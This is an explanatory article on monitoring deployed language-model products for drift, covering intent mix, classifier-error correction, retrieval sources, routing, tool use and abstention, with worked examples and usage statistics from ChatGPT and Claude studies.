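# Monitoring language-model products after release: intents, retrieval sources, routing, tool use and abstention

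## What does an evaluation result assume about the product it describes?

A language-model product is an application built around a large language model, such as a chat assistant, a coding tool or the support agent on a shop's website. Developers usually evaluate such a product before release by sending it a set of requests, comparing each result with some standard of success and reporting the share that passed. After release, they need to monitor how it works for real users, because the product and its use keep changing. Customers ask about new things, staff edit the help pages, the model's supplier ships an update, and an engineer adjusts the rules for handing a case to a person. Tests before release mostly run in controlled settings that cannot account for these changes, as Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* for the US standards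 institute NIST.

Developers monitor a product through signals, which are quantities they compute repeatedly from the product's logs, such as the share of requests that trigger a web search. They compare each signal with a baseline, which is its values in a reference period or in the test set. A lasting departure from the baseline is drift. Drift does not by itself mean that the product has become worse. How it affects an earlier evaluation depends on what that evaluation assumed, and the easiest way to see this is to follow a single request.

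### One request and its trace

Suppose a customer tells a shop's support assistant that they returned a kettle three weeks ago and asks where the refund is. The customer sees one question and one answer, but a modern product goes through several steps to produce that answer.

The product first classifies the request by intent, or kind of request. In *CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026), a set of simulated business tasks for testing agents, a classifier routes an urgent billing complaint to the part of the system that handles such cases, which has its own set of tools. A request classified as unsafe or out of scope gets a fixed refusal at this point. A classification mistake affects later steps, since a refund question misclassified as a billing question also gets the billing tools.

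A router then picks the model. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* describes the router that GPT-5 launched with in August 2025. It chose between a fast model and a slower reasoning model based on the type of conversation, its complexity, the need for tools and any explicit request from the user, such as "think hard about this". Once a user reached a usage limit, smaller versions of the models took over. Two customers who asked the same question on the same day could therefore get answers from different models.

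The answer about the kettle depends on the shop's current refund rules, so the product searches the shop's documents and adds the relevant passages to the prompt, a step called retrieval. The document collections can be large. The simulated bank in *$\tau$-Knowledge* (2026) has 698 documents, some of which are step-by-step protocols that name the tool for each action. Editing one of these protocols can change what the agent does as well as what it tells the customer.

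Next, the model makes tool calls, which are requests to run an outside function. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* describes a refund case in which the agent has to verify the customer's identity, process a refund of at most 100 dollars and send a confirmation. Some tools only read data, while others change it. *CRM-Agent-Bench* has policy gates before the step that writes to the company's records, and a request from an unverified customer stops at those gates, leaving the records unchanged.

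Finally, the product answers or abstains. It abstains whenever it withholds an answer, whether by refusing, admitting it doesn't know or handing over to a person. Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026), in *RADE*, treat the whole sequence as one policy that decides when to retrieve, when to call a larger model, when to verify a draft and when to stop. They argue that evaluations should test this policy rather than the model.

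The linked record of all these steps is a trace. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that sets common formats for software logs, publishes conventions for what a trace should hold. Its *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* gives the record of a model call separate fields for the model the application requested and the model that responded, because a dated version such as "gpt-4-0613" may respond to a request for "gpt-4". Other fields hold the number of tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), how many of them came from a cache, why the model stopped writing and any error. The record of a retrieval can hold the data source, the search query, and an identifier and relevance score for each document.

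In practice a trace may hold much less. Messages and search queries can contain personal data, and tool definitions can be long. OpenTelemetry leaves out these fields and the list of retrieved documents unless a developer opts in to each. A team that keeps the defaults may know that the assistant searched the help pages but not which refund page it found. The standard fields for a model call also don't include the user's intent or abstention, so the developer has to add both or infer them from the text.

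### What a score is conditional on

An evaluation summarizes many such traces in one number, which depends on the test requests, the product's configuration and the scoring rule.

The most familiar assumption is that users will make requests similar to those in the test. Gilda and Gilda (2026), in *Position*, argue that a result applies only to the distribution and conditions under which the testers collected it, and that every score should state its scope and an expiry date. *The Statistical Compass* (2026) likewise argues that a benchmark score "is not a deployment estimand", where an estimand is the quantity a study sets out to estimate. For example, a shop wants to know what share of next month's customers will get the right outcome. A test on conversations collected last spring is a good guide to that share only if both groups of customers ask for similar things.

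Configuration means everything along the request path, including the model, the prompt, the documents, the tools, the router and the rules for declining. Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone*, write the behaviour of a deployed product as B = f(M, S, C), where M is the model, S the scaffolding around it (prompt, memory, retrieval, interface, tools) and C the context of users, tasks and oversight. They imagine two clinical assistants that use the same model. One passes a question about a drug interaction straight to the model. The other makes the model ask for the patient's history, medications and allergies, and withholds a recommendation until it has them. Testing the model alone would not reveal this difference.

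That case is hypothetical, but measured scores also depend on the software around the model. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* reports that changing the scaffold alone moves scores on SWE-bench Verified, a test on real software bugs, by up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking. On tau-bench, which simulates customer service, the developer Minimax reported a gap of 23 percentage points between two programming interfaces to its own model. The prompt and sampling settings matter less. When Epoch AI varied them for an open model on a science test, average scores ranged from 74% to 80%, which is within the noise for 198 questions.

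A second result from Vishwarupe and colleagues suggests that a developer cannot correct an evaluation result for a change of configuration by adding or subtracting a fixed amount. They ran three models under four scaffolds and had coders rate 180 transcripts without knowing which scaffold was in use. The same instruction to help users check the answers raised one model's rating to the top of the scale but left another's unchanged. A developer who changes models therefore cannot assume that a prompt tuned for the old one will have the same effect on the new one.

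Changing the scoring rule can reverse a ranking even if the answers stay the same. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* compares two models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. gpt-5-thinking-mini abstained on 52% of the questions, got 22% right and 26% wrong. The older o4-mini abstained on 1%, got 24% right and 75% wrong. o4-mini is slightly ahead on right answers, but if each wrong answer loses a point, it scores −51 per hundred questions against −4 for gpt-5-thinking-mini. Graders also make mistakes. Anthropic reports that Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on the CORE-Bench benchmark, where the faults included a grader that rejected "96.12" because it expected "96.124991…". The score rose to 95% after researchers fixed the faults and gave the model a less restrictive scaffold. Because both changed together, the two scores don't show how much of the gain was due to the scoring.

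A score is of little use later unless the developer also kept the requests, the configuration and the scoring rule. The score and these three conditions make up the evaluation evidence.

### The formula for overall quality

In an invented example, a shop's support assistant handles billing, account access and refunds. Before release, the shop tests the assistant on 2,000 labelled conversations, with these topics in the same proportions as in its traffic. A conversation counts as correct if it ends as the shop's policy requires, which sometimes means a handover to a person.

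| Intent | Share of traffic | Test conversations | Correct | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Billing | 50% | 1,000 | 940 | 94% |
| Account access | 30% | 600 | 540 | 90% |
| Refunds | 20% | 400 | 280 | 70% |
| All | 100% | 2,000 | 1,760 | 88% |

The overall figure is an average of the three qualities, weighted by traffic:

$$Q = \sum_i w_i \, q_i$$

Here $w_i$ is the share of traffic that belongs to intent $i$, and $q_i$ is the share of those requests that the assistant handles correctly. For the shop, Q = 0.50 × 0.94 + 0.30 × 0.90 + 0.20 × 0.70 = 0.88. The set of shares $w_i$ is the intent mix.

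The average hides the weakness in refunds, which make up a fifth of the traffic but half of the failures (120 of 240). Gilda and Gilda cite a similar case from the classification of toxic comments, where the score was about 89% with categories weighted by frequency and 68% with equal weights. They recommend that testers state how they combine results and, where safety is at stake, report the weakest one, which for the shop would be 70%. On a public leaderboard of 54 models, the five best by average and the five best by weakest result had no model in common. Gilda and Gilda anticipate the objection that the minimum penalizes a system that does nine things well and one badly. Both numbers are useful to the shop, because the average estimates how many customers get a correct outcome and the minimum shows whether some kind of request should not be left to the assistant. Neither accounts for how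 much harm a failure does. A clumsy sentence wastes a moment of a customer's time, but a refund to the wrong person costs money, so Abbas and colleagues would multiply the probability of each failure that can be priced by its cost.

The formula also shows how the score can change when the assistant hasn't. Each percentage point of traffic that shifts from billing to refunds lowers the total by 0.24 points. The same thing can happen within an intent. The 70% for refunds is itself an average, perhaps of simple returns that go well and disputed damage claims that go badly, so the refund score falls if disputes become more common. How much of a change in the score the formula can explain depends on how finely the shop has divided its intents.

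### Four kinds of change

In a mix shift, the shares $w_i$ change but the qualities $q_i$ stay the same. This is the mildest case because the shop can recalculate the score from numbers it already has.

A new kind of request adds a term to the sum whose quality hasn't been measured. If the shop starts to sell gift cards, none of its 2,000 test conversations will be about them, and it has to collect and label gift-card conversations before it can state an overall figure again. The change may also be hard to notice. A classifier that has only three intents may put gift-card questions under billing, and the intent mix will then look much the same as before.

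A system change alters how the product handles the same request, and so alters the $q_i$. This often happens without anyone changing the application's code. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) lists new model versions from the provider, edits to prompt templates and retrieval pipelines, and updates to the document collection as changes that can alter behaviour while the host application stays the same. A model update can change the format of answers or the order of tool calls and so break a workflow that used to work, which *Failure Modes in LLM Systems* (2025) calls "version drift". Heavy traffic alone can also change how the product handles requests. Abbas and colleagues point out that a system close to its capacity may shorten the context, search fewer documents or switch off a verification step.

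The fourth kind is a change in what counts as a right answer. The scoring rule can go out of date even when the requests and the product stay the same. *When Benchmarks Age* (Jiang, Chang and colleagues, 2025) reports that, by July 2025, between 24% and 64% of the reference answers to time-sensitive questions in five widely used tests of factual knowledge were outdated. One test still listed China as the most populous country. GPT-4o-mini lost credit for an up-to-date answer on 17% to 24% of these questions, depending on the test. The figures are approximate because the current answers came from an automated search that was right in about nine of ten sampled cases.

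For the shop, this would happen if a new refund policy cut the return period from 30 days to 14. The old test would then fail an assistant that follows the new rule and pass one that still quotes the old rule. Correcting the labels may take some investigation. *$\tau^\tau$-Bench* (2026) simulates building a support agent for an online retailer whose records contradict one another on some points. A few rules are undocumented, and only the head of support operations knows which version is current.

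Machine learning research has older names for some of these changes. Data drift is a change in the inputs, such as mix shift or new kinds of request. Concept drift is a change in the relation between inputs and desired outputs, such as the one caused by the new refund policy. System change fits neither term well. Xie (2026), in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, notes that drift in a deployed language model can arise in the prompts, the model, the retrieval system, the tools, user feedback or the refusal policy.

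The kinds of change also affect one another, because users adapt to the product. If the assistant handles refunds badly, some customers will call the shop instead. Refunds then make up a smaller share of the assistant's traffic, and Q rises even though no customer is better served.

### The signals and what they check

Live traffic has no reference answers, which Anthropic lists as a weakness of production monitoring. The usual signals therefore indicate whether the conditions of the evaluation still hold, not whether answers are correct, and they detect some changes in those conditions better than others. If a company changed its refund policy without updating its help pages, all seven signals in the table could stay flat while the product's answers about refunds were out of date.

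| Signal | Assumption of the evaluation that it checks |
|---|---|
| Intent mix | Customers ask for the same things, in the same proportions, as in the test conversations. |
| Retrieval sources | The assistant draws on the same documents, in the same versions. |
| Routing | The same models answer the same kinds of request. |
| Tool calls | The assistant looks up and changes records by the same steps, and the tools respond as they did in the test. |
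| Abstention | The assistant declines or hands over the same sorts of request, so the score describes the same share of traffic. |
| Latency | Each request gets as much computation and checking as in the test, even under heavy load. |
| Cost | A typical request takes about as many tokens, model calls and retries as in the test. |

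## What are people asking for, and how is that changing?

A developer has to measure the intent mix to know whether an old score still applies, but standard logs don't record it. Having staff read every conversation would be too slow for a large product and would expose private information, so developers use language models instead. One method is to define categories in advance and have a model assign each message to one of them. The other is to use software to group similar conversations and then name the groups. OpenAI has described the first method in detail, and Anthropic the second.

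### Fixed categories

*How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) classified about 1.1 million messages that people sent to the consumer versions of ChatGPT between May 2024 and June 2025, each sampled from a different conversation. No researcher read the messages. A tool removed personal details, and then a small model, gpt-5-mini, labelled each message according to a written prompt.

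The intent of a message is often unclear without context. "10 more", for example, makes sense after a request for three cultural activities to try with teenagers, so the model also received up to ten earlier messages from the conversation. One prompt had it choose among 24 categories, such as translation, tutoring and computer programming, which the researchers combined into seven topics. Another had it separate messages that were probably part of paid work from the rest. A third had it sort messages into "asking" for information or advice, "doing" (having ChatGPT produce something) and "expressing", which is neither. Each message has a label of every type. A request for a printable recovery plan after a sports injury, for example, counts as practical guidance by topic and as doing by intent.

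The measured mix also depends on which messages enter the sample. The researchers excluded deleted conversations and messages from users who weren't logged in, had opted out of sharing data for training, or gave an age under 18. If people tend to delete conversations about sensitive matters, the sample will underrepresent those topics. OpenAI had also changed the rate at which it stored messages for sampling, so the researchers reweighted the sample to match the true volume of messages over time.

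The researchers checked the labels against human judgments on WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations whose users had agreed to share them, and report that the model's labels correlate highly with people's. According to Thoughtful Technologist's *How People Use ChatGPT*, a critical review of the study, the check used only 149 conversations, and the human annotators often disagreed. Some disagreement is unavoidable because the text may not reveal the user's purpose. Someone who asks for help learning Python may be preparing for a new career or pursuing a hobby.

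### Categories found by clustering

A fixed list of categories is a poor way to find requests nobody anticipated, such as the shop's gift-card questions. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes a system at Anthropic that instead derives the categories from the conversations in five steps.

1. A model extracts facets, which are attributes of a conversation such as its language, its length or a short summary of what the user wanted. The instructions tell the model to leave out private information.
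2. A second model turns each summary into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together. An algorithm called k-means then divides the conversations into a chosen number of clusters. It assigns each conversation to the nearest cluster centre, moves each centre to the average of its members and repeats both steps until the clusters settle.
3. Clio discards every cluster that has too few conversations or too few separate accounts. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a paper on extracting private information from Clio's output, gives 50 conversations as an example of a minimum.
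4. A model reads a sample of the summaries in each cluster and writes a title and a description. Another check removes clusters whose descriptions still contain private information.
5. Clio arranges the clusters in a hierarchy, so that an analyst can start from a few dozen broad groups and move down to thousands of narrow ones.

Tamkin and colleagues put the cost at about 49 dollars per 100,000 conversations, which even a modest product could afford.

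Reviewers read 200 conversations and judged 96% of Clio's summaries accurate. The typical mistake was omitting some of the requests in a long conversation that covered several topics. Reviewers also checked 5,904 cluster assignments and found that on average 3% of the conversations in a cluster did not clearly belong there. This figure doesn't count conversations that belonged in the cluster but ended up elsewhere. In a test of the whole system on 19,476 model-written conversations with known topics, Clio put 94% in the right one of 20 broad categories. In a similar test on harmful requests, it put 84% in the right category. Real users may write less clearly than a model does, so accuracy on their conversations could be lower.

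Tamkin and colleagues also ran Clio on WildChat and found a very different mix of requests from that on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat product. WildChat had many requests to write prompts for an image generator. If WildChat users differ as much from ChatGPT users as from Claude.ai users, the error rates that OpenAI's researchers measured on WildChat may not apply to ChatGPT.

Clustering is better at finding new kinds of request than at tracking them. The minimum cluster size that protects privacy also hides a new intent until enough people have it. The boundaries between clusters are partly arbitrary because conversation types form a continuous range. Clustering next month's data may put the boundaries elsewhere and change a cluster's share even if users ask for the same things. A developer can avoid this by using clusters to discover new intents and then adding those intents to a fixed list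 for counting. Anthropic's Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use Claude, combines the methods in a similar way. It matches conversations to a fixed list of work tasks from O*NET, the US government's database of occupations, and also reports clusters of requests.

Both methods measure the mix of intents across many conversations, so they don't measure one customer's change of intent, such as asking about a bill and then deciding to request a refund.

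### How use of ChatGPT changed

Chatterji and colleagues found that writing, including editing and translation, fell from 36% of messages in July 2024 to 24% a year later. Information-seeking rose from 14% to 24% over the same period. The share of messages unrelated to work rose from 53% in June 2024 to 73% in June 2025. Asking and doing were about equally common in July 2024, but by late June 2025 asking had risen to 51.6% and doing had fallen to 34.6%.

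Total messages grew almost sixfold in that year, from 451 million to 2,627 million a day. Work messages therefore more than tripled, from 213 million to 716 million a day, even though their share fell from 47% to 27%. Although average quality depends on the shares, the number of people who get a bad answer at work depends on the number of work messages.

The researchers conclude that most of the shift away from work came from changing habits among existing users rather than from new users with different needs. They grouped users by the quarter in which they signed up. Non-work messages made up a larger share in later groups, but the share also rose within each group, and among the earliest users it stayed close to the overall figure. Some of the change within a group may still reflect who stayed active, because some users leave and heavy users send more of the messages.

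New features can also change what people ask for. Requests that involve images and other media jumped in April 2025, when ChatGPT gained a new image generator, and then settled well above their earlier level. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) reports another increase, to 7.8% of messages, after the release of ChatGPT Images 2.0 in April 2026. When a launch shifts the mix of requests in this way, test requests collected before it will contain too few examples of the new use.

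These shifts affect average quality because users are more satisfied with some kinds of answer than others. Chatterji and colleagues used a model to judge from the user's next message whether the user seemed satisfied. By this measure, self-expression, which covers small talk, personal reflection and role play, had more than seven good exchanges for every bad one. The ratio was 2.7 for technical help and 1.7 for images and other media. Across all topics, it rose from about three in late 2024 to more than four in July 2025. Some of that rise could have come from the growth of self-expression and the decline of technical help, even if the answers had stayed the same. The growth of media requests would have lowered the ratio.

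OpenAI now regularly publishes usage figures under the name Signals. The 26 October 2026 version draws on a million messages a month from July 2024 to September 2026 (Rijo, 2026, *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024*). The table compares these figures with those of the 2025 study.

| Share of messages | 2025 study: July 2024 | 2025 study: a year later | Signals: July 2024 | Signals: September 2026 |
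|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing | 36% | 24% | 34.1% | 21.4% |
| Practical guidance | about 29% | about 29% | 26.1% | 28.1% |
| Information-seeking | 14% | 24% | – | about 20% |
| Technical help | 12% | about 5% | 13.5% | 4.6% |
| Images and other media | 2% | just over 7% | 2.0% | 8.8% |
| Work-related (2025 study: June) | 47% | 27% | 51.6% | 32.2% |

Practical guidance has been the largest topic in every month since March 2025. The user base has changed. Rijo reports that the share of messages sent by adults under 25 fell from 39.3% in July 2024 to 30.6% in September 2026, while the share from users with typically feminine first names rose from 42.2% to 51.8%.

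The mix of requests within a broad category can also change, and a developer who tracks only the category's share of messages would miss it. *Americans use ChatGPT at work most to make decisions* (Rijo, 2026) reports that, within work use in the United States, requests for advice rose from 5.5% to 9.0% in a year.

### How use of Claude changed

The March edition of the Economic Index (Anthropic, 2026) compares a sample of a million Claude.ai conversations from 5 to 12 February 2026 with one from November 2025. Coursework fell from 19% to 12% of conversations, and personal use rose from 35% to 42%. Use also became more varied, as the ten most common tasks fell from 24% to 19% of the total.

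The school calendar explains part of this, since students in some countries were on winter break in early February. Shares add up to 100%, so a drop in coursework also raises the shares of the other categories. If the three categories cover all conversations, work made up 46% in both samples. If students had sent fewer requests and nothing else had changed, personal use would have risen only to about 38% and work would have risen to 50%. Personal conversations must therefore also have increased, or work conversations decreased, for some other reason.

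Anthropic gives a reason for each. More casual users were signing up from around February, and personal matters made up 44% of the newest users' conversations, compared with 38% for people who had joined a year earlier. Meanwhile, coding was moving from Claude.ai to the API, the interface through which other software calls the model. Much of that traffic comes from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which splits a job into many small calls. Each call gets its own task label, so when a job moves between the products, Anthropic counts it in a different place and in different units.

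The move to the API is clearer in the overall figures over a longer period. Anthropic (2026) reports in the January edition that computer and mathematical tasks fell from a peak of 40% of Claude.ai conversations in March 2025 to 34% in November. The share was 35% in February 2026, according to the March edition, so the move may explain little of the change since November.

The same caution applies to ChatGPT's figures for technical help. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) excludes business accounts and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Chatterji and colleagues suggest that programmers may have moved to such tools. The fall from 13.5% to 4.6% applies only to the chat product, and people may be using language models for more programming than before. The lower share is the right weight for technical help in an evaluation of the chat product, but the developer would need a separate evaluation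 for the coding agent.

New users can change quality even within one kind of request. Anthropic found that conversations, as judged by Claude, succeeded about 5 percentage points more often for people who had signed up at least six months earlier than for newer users. Among conversations on the same narrow task, the gap was about 3 points. Experienced users may have learned to write better requests, or people who got poor results may have left. Either way, a test set built from early users' requests could overstate how well the product will serve later users.

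### Weekends, deadlines and short-lived changes

Until 2026, each edition of the Economic Index relied on a sample from a single week. For the June edition, Anthropic (2026) sampled conversations continuously and found that personal use made up about 35% of conversations on weekdays and just under 50% at weekends. This gap is about twice the change between November and February, so a difference between a Tuesday and a Sunday would be weak evidence of a lasting shift. Sampling whole weeks removes this effect but not the effect of yearly events. Tax questions were eight times as common on 14 April, the day before the US filing deadline, as on an average day in May, and they dropped sharply on 16 April.

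A shop will probably get more questions about returns after Christmas, so for January, the previous January is a better baseline than December. The developer of a new product has no previous year to compare with, and can only note known events and wait to see whether a change persists.

Some changes last for months and then partly reverse. Anthropic tracks "directive" conversations, in which the user hands over a task and Claude completes it with little discussion. Their share on Claude.ai rose from 27% in January 2025 to 39% in August, then fell to 32% in November. Anthropic concluded that the August figure had overstated how fast use was moving towards automation. A test set rebuilt in August to match the new mix would have given these conversations too much weight by November.

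### When the measurement changes

The two series in the table of ChatGPT figures can't be reliably joined into one trend. Work-related messages made up 27% in June 2025 in the study and 32.2% in September 2026 in Signals, but the series already differed by about as much in mid-2024, when the share was 47% in one (June) and 51.6% in the other (July). Joining them also makes information-seeking appear to fall from 24% to about 20%, although *ChatGPT Data* (Southern, 2026) reports that it grew in the new data, by less than in the earlier figures.

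The classification prompts can't explain the gap, because OpenAI says it used the same ones for both. But the samples differ. The study excluded users who reported an age under 18, while Signals includes only accounts with a declared age of at least 18, which seems to leave out people who gave no age. According to the documentation released with the first version of Signals, OpenAI also added random noise to the counts to protect privacy. The noise affects small groups most, such as the users of one US state. The first version used 100,000 messages a month, a tenth of the present number.

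The weekday and weekend figures in Anthropic's June report imply that personal use was at most about 39% over a whole week, compared with 42% in February. But the June figures also cover Cowork, a product for longer tasks, so they don't show that the personal share of Claude.ai use fell.

Revised categories cause the same kind of break. *New conversation topic fields* explains that when Ada, which makes customer-service agents, improved its automatic topics in May 2024, it added new fields for them and kept the old ones. With both sets of labels on the same conversations, a developer can see how much of a jump comes from the new definitions. If last year's conversations have only old labels and this year's have only new ones, the developer has to reclassify a sample of last year's before comparing the two years.

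### Correcting for classifier error

Even with constant categories, the share that a classifier reports is usually not the true share. The correction needs two error rates, which a developer can estimate from messages labelled by people. Sensitivity, $s$, is the proportion of messages in a category that the classifier puts there. The false-positive rate, $f$, is the proportion of all other messages that it puts there by mistake. If the true share is $p$, the observed share is

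$$p_{\text{obs}} = s\,p + f\,(1-p)$$

and solving for $p$ gives

$$p = \frac{p_{\text{obs}} - f}{s - f}$$

Suppose a classifier for tutoring requests has a sensitivity of 90% and a false-positive rate of 5%, and labels 12% of messages as tutoring. The true share is then (0.12 − 0.05) / (0.90 − 0.05), or about 8.2%. Out of 1,000 messages, about 82 are tutoring requests, and the classifier finds 74 of them. It also mislabels about 46 of the other 918, which brings the total to 120. More than a third of the messages labelled as tutoring are therefore about something else, because the false-positive rate applies to a much larger group.

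If the observed share later rises to 16%, the true share is about 12.9%. The classifier shows an increase of 4 percentage points, but the real increase is 4.7. The difference is larger in relative terms, because tutoring appears to have grown by a third but actually grew by more than half. As long as the error rates stay constant, a classifier that is better than chance makes shifts look smaller than they are.

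The classifier's error rates may not stay constant. An increase in false positives from 5% to a little over 9% would also raise the observed share from 12% to 16%, with no change in demand for tutoring. This could happen if the developer replaced the model behind the classifier, or if users began sending a new kind of request that resembles tutoring. Applying the old correction would then show an apparent growth of more than 50% that came entirely from measurement error.

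The correction also depends on how accurately the classifier's error rates were measured. A validation set of 149 conversations, the size reported for OpenAI's classifiers, would contain about 12 tutoring requests if their true share were 8.2%. Missing one more of those 12 would lower the estimated sensitivity by about 8 percentage points. The false-positive rate matters even more for a rare category. If it were 3% instead of 5%, the corrected share would be 10.3% instead of 8.2%.

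A classifier with several categories needs a confusion matrix, a table that gives, for each true category, the proportion of messages that receive each label. If $M_{ij}$ is the proportion of messages truly in category $j$ that receive label $i$, the observed shares are

$$p_{\text{obs},i} = \sum_j M_{ij}\,p_j$$

The developer solves these equations together for the true shares $p_j$. When the classifier often confuses two categories, small errors in the matrix produce large errors in the estimated shares, and it may be better to merge the two categories. A negative share is a sign that the error rates no longer fit the data or that the sample is too small.

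In a sample as large as that of Signals, these errors matter far more than chance. With a million messages, random sampling moves a share near 20% by less than a tenth of a percentage point, but a larger sample does not reduce classifier error. To control that error, a developer can run the same version of the classifier on both periods and have people label a fresh random sample from each. A small product also needs statistical tests to tell a shift from ordinary variation.

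## Which sources does the product draw on, and what happens when they change?

A product's answers can change when the documents it retrieves change, even if customers keep asking the same questions. A retrieval source is a website, index or document collection from which the product fetches text for an answer. The shop's assistant uses only the shop's own help pages, whereas a chat assistant with web search may draw on thousands of sites that its developer doesn't control.

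### From a question to ranked passages

Before any customer asks a question, the product splits its documents into passages and stores them in an index. Many products search this index by meaning. An embedding model computes an embedding for each passage and later for the query, as Clio does for summaries of conversations. The search then ranks the passages by how similar their embeddings are to the query's, usually by cosine similarity:

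$$\text{sim}(q,d) = \frac{q \cdot d}{\lVert q \rVert \, \lVert d \rVert}$$

Here $q$ is the embedding of the query and $d$ that of the passage. Keyword methods such as BM25 instead score a passage by the words it shares with the query, giving rare words more weight. With either method, the product puts only the top few passages into the prompt, so adding one document can push out another. If the shop publishes a page on gift-card refunds and that page ranks third for the kettle question, the passage that used to rank fifth may no longer reach the model.

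With web search, the model also writes its own search queries. Chen and Koudas (2026), in *What Drives AI Citations?*, sent 651 questions about US home internet to a small model behind ChatGPT, 13 times each. The model wrote about four queries per question, consulted 26 pages on average and cited three. It cited 44% of the pages that its search ranked first but under 4% of those ranked 11th to 20th. Position alone explains part of this gap. When the researchers gave the model the same eight sources in different orders, it cited a given source in 60% of answers when that source came first and in 43% when it came last.

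The documents, the index and the embedding model can each change separately. Staff add, edit and delete documents, and a deleted page may stay in the index until the next update. Rebuilding the index can split the text at different points and separate a rule from its exception. A new embedding model produces numbers that are not comparable with the old ones, so the developer has to process the whole collection again. The ranking then changes even if the documents are the same.

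Publishers can block crawlers, the programs that collect web pages, and may admit one company's crawler but not another's. Reddit disallows automated access, so Chen and Koudas did not download its pages, yet it received 13% of the citations in their sample from Google's Gemini. A search supplier can also change its ranking, and a developer can't detect this by watching a public search engine, because the results can differ. For the same queries, 97% of the pages that ChatGPT retrieved were missing from Google's top 50 results.

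A model update can change retrieval. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding ChatGPT Citations*, recorded the searches behind ChatGPT's answers between March and July 2026. GPT-5.3 Instant ran about one query per answer and got 19 candidate pages, while GPT-5.4 Thinking ran about 12 and got 74. The number of cited pages differed much less, at 5.6 and 7.8. For questions in Chinese, GPT-5.2 Instant almost always searched in both Chinese and English, but its successor searched only in English for two thirds of its answers. Some of these differences may come from the questions, because GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 answered fewer of them before OpenAI withdrew the models.

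### The retrieval signals

| Signal | How to compute it | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieval rate | Share of answers for which the product ran a search | Whether the answer needed a search |
| Domain share | Each website's share of all citations | Changes to the pages within a site |
| Concentration | Share of citations that go to the 20 most cited sites | Which sites those are |
| Document age | Median time since publication of the cited pages | Undated pages, and old pages that are still correct |
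| Overlap | Share of results in common when the same query runs on two dates | Edits to a page that keeps its address |
| Empty results | Share of searches that return nothing | Searches that return something irrelevant or unreliable |
| Citation support | Share of cited passages that support the claim they accompany | Whether the passage itself is true |

The shop's assistant cites only the shop's website, so the share of citations from each domain never changes. If staff edit the refund page to cut the return period from 30 days to 14, the page's address also stays the same. To detect the edit, the shop has to log which page each answer used and a hash of that page's text, a short code that changes whenever the text does.

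A fall in the retrieval rate may be harmless or serious, depending on the questions. In *Characterizing Web Search in the Age of Generative AI*, Kirsten, Grosse Perdekamp and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-4o, which could answer with or without searching the web. They asked it for the capitals of 249 countries and territories, and it got every one right without searching. But when they asked for the boxer Ricky Hatton's cause of death soon after he died, it wrongly reported that he was alive.

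Citations are an unreliable substitute for a log of searches. Chen and Koudas found no link in 96% of the answers from Perplexity, an AI search engine. Liu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations*, counted about ten Perplexity citations per question. The studies used different questions, but their results probably differ mainly because Chen and Koudas counted links in text returned through the programming interface, while Liu and colleagues collected citations from the consumer website. A developer who changes the interface or the counting rule could therefore see a large shift in citations without any change in retrieval.

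Liu and colleagues also measured how concentrated citations were on ten AI search platforms, and found that the 20 most cited sites received between 20.5% and 70.8% of each platform's citations. This share tends to fall as a sample grows, because a larger sample includes more sites that the product rarely cites. A developer should therefore compare samples with the same number of answers. Some researchers instead use the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if every site gets the same number of citations and approaches 1 if one site gets nearly all of them.

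The age of the documents a product cites depends on what users ask about. *What Do Chinese-Language Generative Search Engines Cite and Surface?* (2026) reports a median age of 18 days for pages cited on highly time-sensitive questions and 101 days for those cited on the least time-sensitive. If users start asking more about the news, the median age falls even if the index stays the same. A developer can avoid mistaking this for a change in sources by tracking age separately for each kind of request.

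To measure citation support, a person or a model compares each claim with the passage cited for it. The measure needs a rule for claims that have no citation. In Chen and Koudas's data, when ChatGPT mentioned a brand that the question hadn't named, no cited page supported the mention 46% of the time. These brands probably came from the model's training data, and a measure that covers only cited claims would miss such mentions.

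### How quickly the cited pages change

The pages cited in response to the same questions can change quickly. Kirsten and colleagues repeated their queries after two months and found that only 18% of the pages in Google's AI Overviews, the generated summaries above its search results, appeared in both runs, compared with 45% for ordinary Google results. *Scoring With the Engine* (2026) reports that turnover in the cited pages averaged 67% between two consecutive days in June.

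Much of this turnover is random variation rather than drift. When Chen and Koudas ran the same questions twice on one day, ChatGPT's two sets of cited pages overlapped by only 15%. The usual measure of overlap is the Jaccard index, the number of pages the two sets share divided by the number of distinct pages across both. Two answers that cite five pages each and share three have an overlap of 3/7, or 43%. The variation seems to come partly from the search queries, because ChatGPT writes new ones for each answer. In *Ask Again* (2026), Perplexity usually sent the same query each time a question was repeated, and the websites in its answers overlapped by 85% on average. ChatGPT almost never sent the same query, and its overlap was 54%.

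A developer needs to know how much the cited sources differ between two runs when nothing has changed. *Don't Measure Once* (2026) estimates this from repeated runs on the same day. It counts only runs with at least one citation, because an answer without citations has an overlap of zero with every other answer. Only 42% of ChatGPT's runs included a citation, so counting the rest would have made its sources look much less stable.

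To separate drift from daily variation, Chen and Koudas asked their questions every day from 24 June to 21 September 2026 and pooled the answers into two-week windows. They then measured how well a page's citation count, relative to other pages on the same website, matched from one window to another. Within a window, 63% to 67% of the variation between pages was repeatable. The table shows how much of the variation was still shared between windows further apart.

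| Time between windows | ChatGPT | Gemini | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two weeks | 40% | 47% | 22% |
| Ten weeks | 14% | 29% | 0% |

The Perplexity figures are based on few citations. But the decline for ChatGPT and Gemini is too large to be daily noise, so a list of the pages they cited in July would have been a poor guide to those cited in September.

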